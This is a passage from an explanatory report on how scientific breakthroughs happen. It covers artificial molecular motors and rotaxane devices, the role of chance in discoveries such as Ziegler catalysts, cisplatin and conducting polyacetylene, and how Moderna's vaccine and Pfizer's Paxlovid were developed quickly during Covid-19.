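| 1999 | Ben Feringa's light-driven rotary motor | 16 |
| 2002 | 64-bit rotaxane memory | 19 |
| 2007 | 160,000-bit rotaxane memory | 24 |
| 2013 | David Leigh's peptide-making machine | 30 |
| 2015 | Light-driven motors shrink a gel | 32 |
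| 2016 | Motor that runs continuously on chemical fuel | 33 |
| 2022 | Much simpler chemically fuelled motor | 39 |
| 2025 | Chemically fuelled motors shrink a gel | 42 |

The first date, 1983, comes from Science News' *Minuscule machines earn trio 2016 chemistry Nobel* (2016). Sauvage, Stoddart and Feringa shared that prize for machines a thousand times thinner than a hair, according to the official popular account, *How molecules became machines* (2016). With Sauvage's linked rings, chemists could make moving parts, but the rings weren't a design for any particular product. The 43 years since 1983 therefore can't be compared with the seven years between captopril's design and its approval.

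### How can a molecule turn in one direction?

Molecules in a liquid constantly collide, knocking each other's parts back and forth at random. A part that gets a push in the right direction can't coast, because further collisions stop it almost at once. Chemists therefore use a ratchet, a mechanism in which random collisions move the parts and an input of energy makes backward steps less likely than forward ones. Without that energy, the parts would turn equally often in both directions, whatever their shape.

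Feringa's motor runs on light. It has two bulky halves joined by a double bond, and they crowd each other so much that the molecule twists into a helix. *Photochemical Energy Conversion with Artificial Molecular Machines* describes a full turn as four steps. Light rotates the double bond into a strained position, and heat then lets the two halves slip past each other into a more relaxed one. The same two steps then repeat to complete the turn. The light-driven steps can run backwards, but the heat-driven steps release so much strain that they are effectively irreversible.

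The 2022 motor runs on a chemical fuel called a carbodiimide. It consists of two flat rings joined by a single bond, and each ring carries an acid group. The acid groups are too bulky to pass each other, so one ring can't make a full turn around the other unaided. It needs four steps:

1. The fuel removes water from the two acid groups and joins them with a temporary bridge.
2. The bridged groups flip past each other.
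3. Water breaks the bridge, with the help of an additive.
4. The freed acid group swings round the open side of the other ring and returns to its starting position.

These steps could also take the ring round the other way. The motor has two mirror-image shapes, and the fuel and the additive each come in left- and right-handed forms. Each form reacts faster with one shape than with the other, and chemists use this difference to favour one direction.

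Suppose a fraction p of the bridges form from the shape that leads forwards, and a fraction q of them break in the shape that completes a forward turn. The shares of fuel reactions that produce a forward or backward turn are then:

forward = pq

backward = (1 − p)(1 − q)

In the remaining reactions, the bridge forms and breaks in the same shape, so the motor uses fuel without turning. If p and q are both a half, a quarter of the reactions turn the motor in each direction, so there is no net rotation.

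In *Structural Influence of the Chemical Fueling System on a Catalysis-Driven Rotary Molecular Motor*, Liu, Mrad and colleagues (2025) used this independence to improve the fuel and the additive separately. They tried nine handed fuels, but the one they chose raised p only to about 0.56. Their best additive raised q to about 0.95. With both, about 53% of the fuel reactions should turn the motor forwards and 2% backwards, or about 24 forward turns for every backward one. They measured this predicted ratio when they ran both together on a version of the motor with one rotation blocked.

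They could not choose the additive by theory alone, so they tested many candidates. The best one had a q of only about 0.74 until they used more water and more of the additive. This additive also reacted with the motor. At high fuel concentrations the reaction produced an unwanted compound, so they had to add the fuel very slowly.

Wang, Olivieri and colleagues (2025), in *A Catalysis-Driven Dual Molecular Motor*, aimed for speed instead. They put two rotors on a shared central ring, so that the rotors turn in opposite directions, and used a smaller fuel that reacts faster but has no handedness.

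| Motor | Forward turns per backward turn | Fuel that produces net rotation | Time per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original single motor, 2022 | 3 | 14% | about 3.5 hours |
| Single motor with improved fuel and additive, 2025 | 24 | 51% | about 40 hours |
| Dual motor, 2025 | 1.5 | 9% | about 4 minutes |

The 3.5-hour figure follows from Wang and Olivieri's finding that the dual motor initially ran about 90 times as fast as the original. The 4-minute figure is the time one rotor takes to turn once relative to the other, so each rotor takes about 8 minutes to turn once relative to the centre. The team kept the dual motor running at this rate for 100 minutes, or about 24 turns of one rotor relative to the other.

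Incarbone and De Gioia's *Recent Advancements in Information Ratchet Design* (2026) calls this the fastest sustained rotation measured in an artificial small-molecule motor, though still orders of magnitude slower than biological motors. The record probably applies only to motors that run on chemical fuel, because Liu and colleagues cite a light-driven motor from 2015 that turned about a thousand times a second.

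### The 160,000-bit memory

The memory used rotaxanes as switches. James Heath's group at Caltech built it with molecules from Stoddart's group. Green's doctoral thesis, *Ultra-dense crossbar molecular memory circuits*, describes how it worked and how often it failed.

The ring in each rotaxane carries positive charges and has two places to sit on its axle. At rest, more than 90% of the rings sit at the preferred place. A positive voltage pulse removes electrons from that place, which becomes positively charged and pushes the ring to the other one. The ring stays there for a while after the pulse ends, and more current can flow through the molecule. This state represents a 1. A negative pulse returns the ring to the preferred place, which represents a 0. A much smaller voltage reads the bit without changing it.

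Heath's group laid 400 titanium wires across 400 silicon wires, with a single layer of rotaxanes in between. Each crossing held about 350 molecules, and the whole memory was about the size of a white blood cell. It had 100 billion crossings per square centimetre, while ordinary computer memory in 2005 held 1.5 billion bits in the same area.

The group could not use the memory at that density because its electrical contacts were so wide that each touched two to four wires. As a result, most of the bits the group tested combined several crossings. Of the 128 combined bits tested, about half showed some response, but only about 25% had a large enough difference between 1 and 0 to count as good. The group used 24 of the good ones to store the letters "CIT".

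Writing a bit took a 0.2-second pulse, so writing 160,000 bits one at a time would take nearly nine hours. A stored 1 faded after about 90 minutes on average. This need not have been a serious problem, since computers already keep rewriting their ordinary memory, which otherwise loses its data in well under a second. But most of the good bits failed after about six write cycles, so rewriting them every hour would have worn them out within a day.

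Green says that nearly all the bits worked in devices with larger, more widely spaced wires, so the molecules did not cause most of the initial defects. Green suspects that most came from etching the titanium into such narrow strips. The wear is harder to explain. Larger devices survived 100 to 1,000 cycles, and Green suggests that molecules at the edge of a crossing are more exposed to damage. If so, making the memory denser also made it wear out sooner, because a square crossing 16 nanometres wide has about 440 times as much edge relative to its area as one of the larger devices.

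Heath told Scientific American in *Futuristic High-Density Molecular Memory Chip Unveiled* that the main goal was a technique for manufacturing at molecular dimensions, not a memory. The project did much better as a test of manufacturing, because the group made about 50 of the circuits and the four it fully tested gave similar results.

### The peptide-making machine

Leigh's machine is a rotaxane with amino acids attached along its axle, where they block the ring's path. The ring carries a reactive arm that removes the first amino acid it reaches and adds it to the end of a growing chain. This clears the way to the next one, so the ring collects the amino acids in their order on the axle.

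The first version took 36 hours to add three amino acids, according to Chemistry World's *Bio-inspired molecular machine can piece together three amino acids*. A 2014 version added four in 48 hours, the same average of 12 hours per amino acid. A bacterial ribosome, the machine that makes proteins in a cell, adds roughly 15 a second, more than 600,000 times as fast. Leigh called the work a proof of concept and did not intend it as a substitute for the ribosome.

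The machine was much better at accuracy. De Bo, Kuschel and colleagues, in *Efficient Assembly of Threaded Molecular Machines for Sequence-Specific Synthesis*, recovered 53% of the possible product from the 2014 version and detected no chains with a missing or misplaced amino acid. But each machine makes only one chain, because the ring comes off the end of the axle with the chain attached, leaving the axle empty.

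To check the result, De Bo and colleagues made the same peptide by conventional methods, which shows that chemists could already make it without the machine.

### What comes closest to practical use?

Gels offer the clearest evidence that molecular motors can do work on a visible scale. *Transducing chemical energy through catalysis by an artificial molecular motor* (Wang, Borsley and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the 2022 motor built into a network of polymer chains. As the motors turn, they twist neighbouring chains around each other. A square of gel 10 millimetres wide shrank to about 70% of its original volume in seven days, by which time each motor had made about five turns. The gel also became stiffer.

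The team's control experiments gave strong evidence that rotation caused the shrinking. The gel did not shrink when the researchers blocked the motors' acid groups, or when they used a fuel and additive without handedness, even though the motors still consumed that fuel. Switching to the opposite-handed fuel and additive made a shrunken gel expand for five hours as the chains untwisted, then shrink again as they twisted the other way.

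The experiments don't show that the motor gel is better than existing materials. Other gels already change shape in response to acidity, using molecules that act as switches, and the experiments did not compare the motor gel with any of these. One possible advantage is that the motor gel stayed contracted for several months after its fuel ran out. But it took a week to contract, and required specially made fuel and a mixture of water and an organic solvent.

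Chemists have also built molecular pumps, which use ratchets to move molecules to places where they would not otherwise collect. In 2021 Stoddart's group attached pumps to a porous solid and used them to draw ring-shaped molecules out of the surrounding solution. Pumps could in principle collect more than ordinary adsorption, which stops when molecules leave a surface as fast as they arrive. This was a new way to adsorb molecules, but the rings were designed to fit the pumps. An industrial adsorbent would have to capture something worth capturing, such as a pollutant, and do it more cheaply than a passive solid.

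Light-driven motors have a wider range of proposed uses. *Strategies towards designing visible and near-infrared light driven molecular motors* describes motors that bend or relax soft materials, change the colour of liquid crystals, or store light energy and release it later as heat. According to the paper, motors driven by visible and near-infrared light could work deep inside a material. Such motors would also help in medicine, where light has to pass through tissue. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial molecular motors in biological applications*, review research on biological uses, including in cancer and drug delivery. A motor-driven drug carrier would need to outperform simpler carriers with no moving parts.

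Of these devices, only the memory clearly beat an established product on a measure customers care about, and only in the density of its crossings.

### Why are there no products?

Difficult synthesis held back the peptide machine. Chemists made the first version through a long series of reactions, ending with a low-yield step that threaded the ring onto the axle. De Bo and colleagues instead made a small rotaxane first and attached it to the finished axle. Their three main assembly steps had yields of 50%, 70% and 90%, or about 32% overall. This was a large improvement, but most of the material was still lost, and each machine works only once. Synthesis is a weaker explanation for what held back the motors in gels, because the 2022 design is small and the gel itself forms in ten minutes.

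Fatigue ruled out the memory as a product, but there is little evidence that it stopped the chemically fuelled motors. The motors in the gel kept using fuel after the gel stopped shrinking. The shrinking stopped because the twisted chains had come to resist as strongly as the motors could turn them. However, five turns in a gel and 24 in a flask are little evidence of whether a motor would survive the millions of turns that a practical machine might need.

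Combining the motion of many molecules is a more general problem. Engineers can often get more power from an ordinary motor by making it bigger, but Wang, Olivieri and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for a molecule. Living things instead make many motors work together, as in muscle. To do the same, chemists need to fix the motors in place, point their forces in a useful direction and keep them supplied with energy. *Multi‐Stimulus Triggered Programmable Transformation of Molecular Motor Based Chiral Supramolecular Polymers* says that research on repeated, one-way motion has largely been limited to single molecules. The gels show that larger motion is possible, but they only have to shrink, which doesn't require the motors to point the same way.

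The most important reason is probably that nobody has found a task for which an artificial motor is the best solution. A better motor would not have made the memory competitive, for example. Green quotes the industry's 2005 forecast that ordinary chips would reach half the memory's density by 2020, and those chips have no delicate layer of molecules to protect. Shape-changing gels and adsorbents also have simpler rivals.

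Making new kinds of polymer may be the best candidate for such a task. De Bo and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had solved the problem of joining unnatural building blocks in an exact order. *Sequence-Specific β‑Peptide Synthesis by a Rotaxane-Based Molecular Machine* (De Bo, Gall and colleagues, 2017) reported a machine that joins a type of amino acid that ribosomes generally don't accept. But chemists have to put the building blocks in order on the axle before the machine can join them, and repeat this for every chain. A ribosome can read the same strand of RNA many times, and Leigh said in 2013 that he wanted to make a machine whose track could also be read more than once.

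## Were the breakthroughs designed or found by accident?

Chance contributed to many breakthroughs but was seldom enough on its own. One study found that chance played a part in 6% of drugs, or 24% if the count includes later drugs that resemble them. Accidents also led to cheaper ways of making plastics, a major cancer drug and a plastic that conducts electricity. Researchers needed months or years of deliberate work to make each of these discoveries useful.

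### What counts as serendipity?

Serendipity is a valuable finding that researchers either were not looking for or reached by a route they had not planned. In *Serendipity*, Yaqub (2016) collected more than a hundred examples, starting from the private papers of the sociologist Robert Merton, and sorted them by whether the researchers had a particular problem in mind and which problem they ended up solving.

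| Type | Particular problem in mind? | Problem solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertonian | Yes | The same one, by an unexpected route | After ten years of trying to make rubber withstand heat, Charles Goodyear accidentally let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
| Walpolian | Yes | A different one | Pfizer tested Viagra for chest pain and found that it treated erectile dysfunction |
| Bushian | No | One that already existed | A chemist studying the general properties of sugar noticed a sweet taste on his hands and discovered saccharin |
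| Stephanian | No | One that came up later | A chemist dropped a flask that cracked without scattering, then heard about injuries from flying glass in car accidents |

It is often hard to tell which type a discovery is. Goodyear had a particular aim, but someone who looked only at the moment when the rubber touched the stove might miss it. A sugar importer paid for the saccharin research, so that work may have been more targeted than it looks.

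Two of the four types come from targeted research, so an accidental discovery is not evidence that the researchers had no plan. Yaqub did not check whether the stories were true, and Merton thought many were exaggerated or legendary. The stories are therefore a better guide to what kinds of accident happen than to how often they happen.

### How many drugs did chance help to find?

Hargrave-Thomas, Yu and Reynisson (2012), in *Serendipity in anticancer drug discovery*, searched three books and a paper for accounts of drugs discovered by luck. They counted an account only if it included both a chance event and someone who recognised its value. They then looked for drugs chemically similar to these with the same use, and compared the totals with the 1,437 small-molecule drugs on the market.

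| How chance was involved | Drugs | Share of all drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance event in a laboratory | 31 | 2.2% |
| Unexpected benefit in patients | 53 | 3.7% |
| Similar to one of those 84 drugs | 263 | 18.3% |
| Total | 347 | 24.1% |

For cancer drugs, the total was 31 out of 88, or 35%.

The 24% figure is hard to defend as a measure of chance discovery. Three-quarters of the drugs it counts are similar to an original drug, and chemists made many of them on purpose once they had that original to copy. Penicillin alone adds 21 similar drugs. Similarity also doesn't prove that one drug led to another, since the list includes adrenaline and progesterone, which are natural hormones.

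The 6% figure has problems too. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues count captopril as a laboratory accident, although Cushman and Ondetti designed the molecule from a model of its target. The effect of snake venom on that target was a surprise, so whether captopril counts as an accident depends on which step one considers. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues also list imatinib among drugs that turned out to treat something other than the intended condition.

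They suspect the true share is higher, because they used only four sources and researchers may leave luck out of their published accounts. But two of the four sources have titles that celebrate chance, so those two may overstate its role. *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?* (2025) concludes that purely accidental drug discoveries are fairly rare. Typically, researchers made a chance observation, often in laboratory animals, and then deliberately tested it in patients.

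### Did discovery start from a target or an effect?

Drugs can also be sorted by whether discovery started from a chosen protein (target-based) or from a useful change in cells, animals or people (effect-based). Effect-based discovery can be deliberate, as when a company tests thousands of compounds on diseased cells to find one that helps, but it doesn't require a theory of how the drug works.

Swinney and Anthony (2011), in *How were new medicines discovered?*, classified 259 drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2008 by how they were discovered. Of these, 75 were first-in-class, meaning they worked in a new way, and 50 of the 75 were small molecules. Researchers had found 28 of the 50 by observing the effects of compounds and 17 by starting from a molecular target. For nine of the 28, the mechanism was still unknown in 2011. Drugs for the brain and nervous system were mostly found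 through their effects (seven to one), while cancer drugs were more often found by starting from a target (five to three).

Targets were much more useful for finding drugs that worked in a known way. Researchers found 83 of these follower drugs by starting from a target and 30 by looking for an effect.

Researchers at the drug company Novartis later extended the period to 2013 and reached the opposite conclusion about first-in-class drugs. They traced 78 of 113 to a target and 33 to other starting points. Part of the difference is that they counted biologics as target-based, while Swinney and Anthony kept them separate. Counting the 25 biologics in the earlier study as target-based would have put target-based drugs ahead by 42 to 28. But even without biologics, the Novartis researchers found more drugs that started from a target (45 small molecules) than drugs that did not (33).

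Timing probably explains some of the rest. Biologists gained the tools to work on chosen proteins around 1985, and all but four of the 33 originated before then. Many drugs approved around 2000 were therefore too old to have come from the newer method. Swinney and Anthony considered this delay and saw little sign of it, but they had only ten years of approvals to examine.

Judging by the Novartis count, chance can also affect a project long before it begins. Only eight of the 33 drugs came from testing large numbers of compounds for an effect. The other 25 started from compounds people already knew to be active, often because of a lucky finding decades earlier.

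Sadri (2023), in *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?*, reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents from the past 150 years and traced only 9.4% of approved small-molecule drugs to target-based tests. *A Knowledge‐Guided Graph Learning Approach Bridging Phenotype‐ and Target‐Based Drug Discovery* gives Sadri's count as 123 out of 1,144, or 10.8%. The low share is weak evidence against target-based discovery, since many of the drugs are older than the tests.

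Sadri's better argument is that even target-based drugs rely on their effects on other proteins, and that researchers unknowingly select for these effects when they test compounds in cells and animals. *A Decade in a Systematic Review* provides some support for this. It reports that several cancer drugs turned out not to work through their supposed targets, and that 7–18% of FDA-approved drugs have no defined target.

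### Ziegler and the trace of nickel

In the early 1950s, Karl Ziegler's group at a coal research institute in Mülheim, Germany, was growing carbon chains on aluminium. Ethylene molecules slotted in one after another between the aluminium and the chain, each adding two carbon atoms. The group wanted longer chains, but the chains kept breaking off before they were long enough to make a useful plastic.

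Around the beginning of 1953, a doctoral student named Erhard Holzkamp ran the reaction and got almost nothing but butene, which is two ethylene molecules joined together. The group searched for the cause and found a trace of nickel in the steel reaction vessel. The nickel was making the chains break off after a single step. Accounts differ on whether it was left over from an earlier experiment or came out of the steel.

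The group then tested compounds of other metals to see what they did. Some behaved like nickel, but in October a zirconium compound filled the vessel with solid polyethylene. A titanium compound soon worked even better, at room temperature and ordinary pressure, while existing polyethylene factories needed more than a thousand atmospheres. In 1954 Giulio Natta in Milan used Ziegler's type of catalyst to make polypropylene, and by 1957 an Italian factory was producing it. The same catalysts also led industrial chemists to metathesis.

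This was Mertonian serendipity, since the group got its long chains by investigating why one experiment had produced very short ones. But chemists would probably have found a low-pressure route to such plastics even without the nickel. In 1951 Paul Hogan and Robert Banks, at the American oil company Phillips Petroleum, had already made solid plastics from propylene and ethylene with a chromium catalyst while trying to make ingredients for petrol.

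### Cisplatin and the long bacteria

Barnett Rosenberg, a biophysicist at Michigan State University, noticed that the structure that separates the chromosomes in a dividing cell looks like iron filings around a magnet. This made him wonder whether an electric field would affect cell division. He and Loretta Van Camp passed an alternating current through a culture of bacteria, using platinum electrodes because platinum hardly reacts with anything. The bacteria stopped dividing but grew into threads up to 300 times their normal length.

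The effect came from platinum that had dissolved and combined with ammonium and chloride in the liquid that fed the bacteria, not from the electric field. Rosenberg's group reported the effect in 1965 and then worked out which platinum compounds could produce it. The most important was cisplatin, which the Italian chemist Michele Peyrone had first made in the 1840s.

Cisplatin has two chlorine atoms side by side on a platinum atom. In a cell, the chlorine comes off and the platinum binds to two nearby bases in the DNA. This bends the DNA and makes it hard to copy. Rosenberg reasoned that a compound that stopped bacteria from dividing might also stop tumours, and in 1968 his group found that cisplatin worked against tumours in mice. Doctors first gave it to patients in 1971. The drug damaged their kidneys so badly that it might have been abandoned, but doctors learned to limit the damage by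 giving patients large amounts of fluid. The FDA approved it in 1978, 13 years after the report on the bacteria and more than 130 years after Peyrone made it.

### Polyacetylene and the wrong amount of catalyst

Polyacetylene is the plastic that Yoshino later tried as a battery anode. Natta first made it in 1958 with a Ziegler-type catalyst. The product was a dark powder that was hard to study because it would not melt or dissolve.

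In 1967 Hyung Chick Pyun, a visiting researcher, tried to make polyacetylene in the Tokyo laboratory where Hideki Shirakawa worked. By Shirakawa's account, Pyun used about a thousand times too much catalyst after confusing two units. The acetylene reacted so quickly that it formed a film on the surface of the liquid. Shirakawa learned to make this film smooth and silvery. It looked like metal but conducted electricity poorly.

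Shirakawa's film might have remained a curiosity if the chemist Alan MacDiarmid had not visited Tokyo in 1975. MacDiarmid was studying a golden compound of sulphur and nitrogen that conducted electricity, and he invited Shirakawa to the University of Pennsylvania. In 1976 they and the physicist Alan Heeger tried exposing the film to bromine because bromine had already improved the golden compound. The film's conductivity rose about ten million times. Bromine removes electrons from the plastic, leaving gaps that let charge move along the chains.

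Yaqub argues that an error is unlikely to produce a breakthrough on its own. Somebody also has to recognise that the result is odd, and people with other skills may have to work on it. Polyacetylene required both, and the process took nine years. Even then, it broke down too easily in air to become a common conductor, and manufacturers have mostly used similar but more stable plastics.

### Could a better theorist have done without the accidents?

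One view is that useful surprises come only from contact with real materials, so design cannot replace experiment. The biologist Salvador Luria recommended "controlled sloppiness", meaning experiments that are slightly untidy in ways the researcher knows about. In an example Yaqub gives, many scientists had measured how well bacteria survive ultraviolet light, always keeping the other lighting constant. Two less careful researchers sometimes left their samples near a window and discovered that daylight greatly changes how many survive. A theorist could not have calculated this effect without first thinking that daylight might matter.

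The opposing view is that an accidental discovery shows a gap in theory that a better theorist could have closed. Physicists predicted pulsars about three decades before astronomers found them, and the background radiation left over from the early universe about two decades before. Both discoveries were accidents only because the discoverers didn't know about the predictions. Astronomers who knew about them would have been less surprised, but they would still have had to confirm them by observation, which was impossible until suitable instruments existed.

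The philosopher Copeland criticises accounts of discovery in which all the important steps happen in the mind, and argues that chance and reason work together. The three accidents fit this view, though theory could have replaced chance more easily in some than in others.

Conducting polyacetylene is the strongest example of a breakthrough that could have been designed from theory. By 1968, engineers were already changing the conductivity of silicon by adding impurities that supply or remove electrons. That year, two American chemists reported that pressed polyacetylene powder conducted better after exposure to gases that attract electrons. Someone could have combined these ideas before 1976, even without the film.

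A theorist might have suspected that cisplatin could treat cancer, because doctors already used cancer drugs that attach to DNA at two points, and cisplatin's two chlorine atoms suggest that it could do the same. But theory could not have shown whether patients would tolerate it, or that it would work unusually well against testicular cancer. Testing a wide enough range of known compounds on tumours in mice could also have found the drug.

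Ziegler's catalysts are the hardest case, since nobody in 1953 could calculate how a titanium compound would affect ethylene. Chemists had to find out by experiment, but they didn't need luck, because they could have tested the same metals without the nickel if they had thought it worthwhile. The first view is therefore more convincing as an argument for experiments than for accidents.

### What evidence would separate the two views?

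The important question is whether the information needed to predict the result already existed. More stories of accidents won't settle it, because any surprise shows only that somebody's theory was incomplete.

Researchers could test this by training a computer model only on what scientists had published before a discovery, then asking it to rank possible experiments. If a model limited to chemistry from before 1953 put titanium and aluminium compounds near the top of its list for ethylene, that would support the second view. The list would have to be short, since a model that recommended every metal would save no work. The test would also be invalid if the training data included any later chemistry.

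A test on new experiments would avoid that problem. Theorists would record their predictions for a large set of experiments, including some chosen at random, and chemists would run them all. The random ones are needed because chemists who try only what theorists recommend never find out what the theorists missed. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 experiments gave something useful. If eight of those were among the theorists' top 50, chemists could have run only those 50 and missed two discoveries. If only one was, the other nine would have come from experiments that the predictions gave chemists no reason to try.

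## How fast has development gone when speed was the priority?

How long experiments take depends partly on how many people work on them and how long each step waits for money or permission. From early 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, some developers had far more money, staff and attention from regulators than usual, which lets researchers compare their projects with earlier ones. Moderna took just over 11 months to go from designing its vaccine to emergency authorisation in the United States. Pfizer took 17 months to go from first making the drug nirmatrelvir to emergency authorisation. Among earlier drugs, captopril took almost six years from molecule to approval, and saquinavir and imatinib took at least five. Because money, staff and attention all increased together, it is hard to tell how much each one helped.

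### Moderna's vaccine

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries a cell's instructions for making a protein. Moderna's vaccine contains mRNA for the spike protein on the surface of the coronavirus. The recipient's cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it. Researchers can design such a vaccine from the virus's genetic sequence, without having the virus itself.

Chinese authorities shared the new coronavirus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) settled the vaccine's design two days later, according to Pharma's Almanac (2020). They were unusually well prepared. Boston Magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna's Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine* reports that they had already agreed to use the new virus for a dry run to test how quickly they could respond to a future threat. Moderna's record at the time was ten months, for a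 Zika vaccine.

| Date | Step | Days since design |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2020 | Moderna and the NIH settle the sequence | 0 |
| 7 February | Moderna completes the first batch for trials | 25 |
| 24 February | Moderna ships the batch after testing it | 42 |
| 16 March | Phase 1 begins | 63 |
| 29 May | Phase 2 begins | 137 |
| 27 July | Phase 3 begins | 196 |
| 30 November | Moderna applies for emergency authorisation | 322 |
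| 18 December | The FDA authorises the vaccine | 340 |

Moderna started each trial of its Covid-19 vaccine before the previous one had ended. It planned to begin phase 3 once it had phase 1 results for the chosen dose, a phase 2 safety report, and evidence that the vaccine protected animals without making the disease worse (Moderna, 2020). The phase 1 volunteers still had check-ups scheduled for spring 2021, months after the FDA authorised the vaccine.

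*nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic* describes Moderna's phase 3 trial, which involved 30,420 people at 99 centres. Half received the vaccine and half a placebo, in two injections 28 days apart. To apply for emergency authorisation, Moderna needed a median of two months' follow-up after vaccination (Healio, 2020). It reached that point about four months after the trial began, having spent roughly one month recruiting the first half of the volunteers, one waiting between injections and two on follow-up. By then 185 people in the placebo group had fallen ill with Covid-19, compared with 11 in the vaccine group.

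Clinical Trials Arena reports that CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, agreed to pay for manufacturing little more than a week after the vaccine's design was settled. The US government eventually committed $4.1 billion to research, development and the advance purchase of 200 million doses, according to HealthDay's *Advisory committee votes to recommend EUA for Moderna vaccine* (2020).

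### What Moderna could reuse

Researchers had solved three problems before anyone had heard of Covid-19:

- **The immune system attacked the mRNA.** *The Academic Basis and Promise of mRNA Vaccines* describes a 2005 paper by Katalin Karikó, Drew Weissman and others. They found that modified nucleosides (altered versions of RNA's building blocks) greatly reduced this reaction and increased the amount of protein that cells made.
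- **The mRNA broke down before it reached cells.** Lipid nanoparticles, tiny bubbles of fat, protect it and help it to enter. Moderna had tested an earlier version in people in an influenza vaccine, in a trial that Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Moderna* dates to December 2015.
- **The spike protein changed shape.** The immune system needs to recognise the spike as it looks before the virus enters a cell. In 2017 researchers working on MERS, a related coronavirus, reported that swapping two of the spike's amino acids for proline held it in that shape. Moderna's vaccine has the equivalent two changes.

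The vaccine took 15 years, counting from the 2005 paper. The 11-month figure is the time needed to make a new product with a technology that already existed in outline, so it is a poor guide to how long an unfamiliar kind of machine would take. But 15 years isn't the minimum for a new technology, because for most of that time nobody was in as much of a hurry.

Urgency and similar technology did not guarantee success. The German company CureVac also made an mRNA vaccine in lipid nanoparticles, but it was only 48.2% effective, according to *Viral vector and nucleic acid vaccines against COVID-19*. One reason may be that CureVac used unmodified nucleosides. It also used a lower dose and tested the vaccine later, against newer variants.

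### Nirmatrelvir

Like HIV, the coronavirus that causes COVID-19 needs a protease to cut its proteins into working parts. Pfizer's scientists looked for ways to block the protease of the related SARS virus in 2003, but stopped when the outbreak ended because there was no longer a market for such a drug (Michigan Public's *How Pfizer developed a COVID pill in record time* (2021)). The two coronaviruses have similar proteases, so Pfizer returned to this work in early 2020.

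The best compound from 2003 blocked the new protease well, but patients would have absorbed it poorly as a pill. *Antiviral Drug Discovery for the Treatment of COVID-19 Infections* reports that Pfizer began testing it as an intravenous drug in late 2020. The company also wanted a pill because antivirals work best early in an infection, when most people are still at home.

Pfizer's chemists designed, made and tested about 600 compounds over roughly four months. They had thousands of options and used computer predictions, including machine learning, to choose which ones to make (Singh, 2023, *Development of Oral Antiviral for COVID-19*). On 22 July 2020 they made nirmatrelvir, one of about 20 compounds they prepared that day (Halford, 2023, *How to Scale Up a Lifesaving Molecule in a Matter of Months*). They averaged about five compounds a day, whereas Squibb had made roughly one every nine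 days when developing captopril.

| Date | Step | Months since first synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2020 | Chemists first make nirmatrelvir | 0 |
| March 2021 | Phase 1 begins | 8 |
| 16 July 2021 | First patient joins the combined phase 2 and 3 trial | 12 |
| October or November 2021 | Pfizer applies for emergency authorisation | 15–16 |
| 22 December 2021 | The FDA authorises the drug | 17 |
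| 25 May 2023 | The FDA gives full approval | 34 |

Pfizer again relied on older work. The body breaks nirmatrelvir down quickly, so the company paired it with ritonavir, the HIV drug that doctors already used to keep saquinavir in the blood for longer. The combination is called Paxlovid. *Development of the Commercial Manufacturing Process for Nirmatrelvir in 17 Months* (Allais, Connor and colleagues, 2023) describes how suppliers restarted production of one of nirmatrelvir's building blocks, which they had made for a hepatitis C drug withdrawn in 2015. Pfizer had used another building block in 2001 in a drug candidate against the common cold virus.

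The main trial measured how many patients went into hospital with Covid-19 or died within 28 days. Among those treated within five days of their first symptoms, 9 of 977 patients on Paxlovid were hospitalized or died, compared with 64 of 989 on placebo. The effect was so large that Pfizer stopped the trial early.

### Which delays shrank?

Pfizer saved time most obviously by not waiting between steps. It normally pauses at several points to decide whether a drug deserves more money than its other projects. For nirmatrelvir, managers assumed success and paid for later steps before they had the results of earlier ones. The company bought raw materials before it knew the drug worked, and studied the drug's effects in people with kidney or liver disease while the main trial was running. Pfizer spent nearly $1.5 billion before authorisation, much of which it would have lost if the drug had failed.

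Pfizer solved one manufacturing problem much faster than usual. The chemists had been using a lithium salt to make part of the molecule. In batches of more than 100 kilograms, it formed hairlike needles that turned the mixture into a thick slurry and clogged the reactors. Pfizer set up an extra team, which chose a sodium salt as the replacement. Allais and colleagues report that the new process went from a few grams in a laboratory to the commercial factory in 13 weeks, which would normally take two to three years. Abundant staff and money greatly shortened the time needed to fix the problem.

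Regulators also worked faster. The FDA took 18 days to decide on Moderna's application. Katayama and Shikano (2025), in *Accelerated therapeutic development during COVID-19*, studied 14 Covid-19 treatments that received emergency authorisation and found that the FDA reviewed all of them faster than usual.

Some of this speed came at the expense of other projects. John Ragan, a chemist who worked on nirmatrelvir, told Halford that at Pfizer "everything else was on hold". The company found five to seven suppliers for each starting material instead of the usual two. In *A lightspeed approach to pandemic drug development*, Anderson (2022) argues that Pfizer could use the same approach for other diseases. Ragan is more doubtful, as are Allais and colleagues, because a company cannot give every drug priority or risk so much money on each one. Both sides could be partly right, since a company may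 be able to afford to overlap two trials for many drugs but can take staff from every other project for only a few at a time.

### Which delays remained?

The companies could not shorten the time volunteers' bodies took to respond. Moderna had to wait four weeks between each volunteer's injections, and Pfizer had to wait 28 days to see whether each patient stayed out of hospital.

Moderna also had to wait for volunteers to catch the virus. If infections had been a tenth as common, the same trial would have recorded about 20 cases by November instead of 196. To reach 196 cases, Moderna would have needed ten times as many volunteers or about ten times as long.

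Larger trials are better at finding rare side effects, but they can still miss very rare or delayed ones. About 15,000 people received the vaccine in phase 3. If a side effect affects one person in 5,000, there is a 5% chance that none of them would have it. If it affects one in 50,000, the chance is 74%. Side effects that take a year to develop would not appear in two months, however many people took part. Shortly before the FDA's decision, Medical Xpress (2020) reported that nobody yet knew how long the protection would last, and that Moderna's study was due to continue for two years. The vaccine did not receive a full licence until 31 January 2022, according to *Advances in COVID-19 mRNA vaccine development*.

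Emergency authorisation comes slightly before a product is known to be reliable. With Paxlovid, it was unclear who would benefit. The main trial enrolled unvaccinated people at high risk, and a later trial in vaccinated people found that the drug did not speed up recovery (*An update on COVID-19*).

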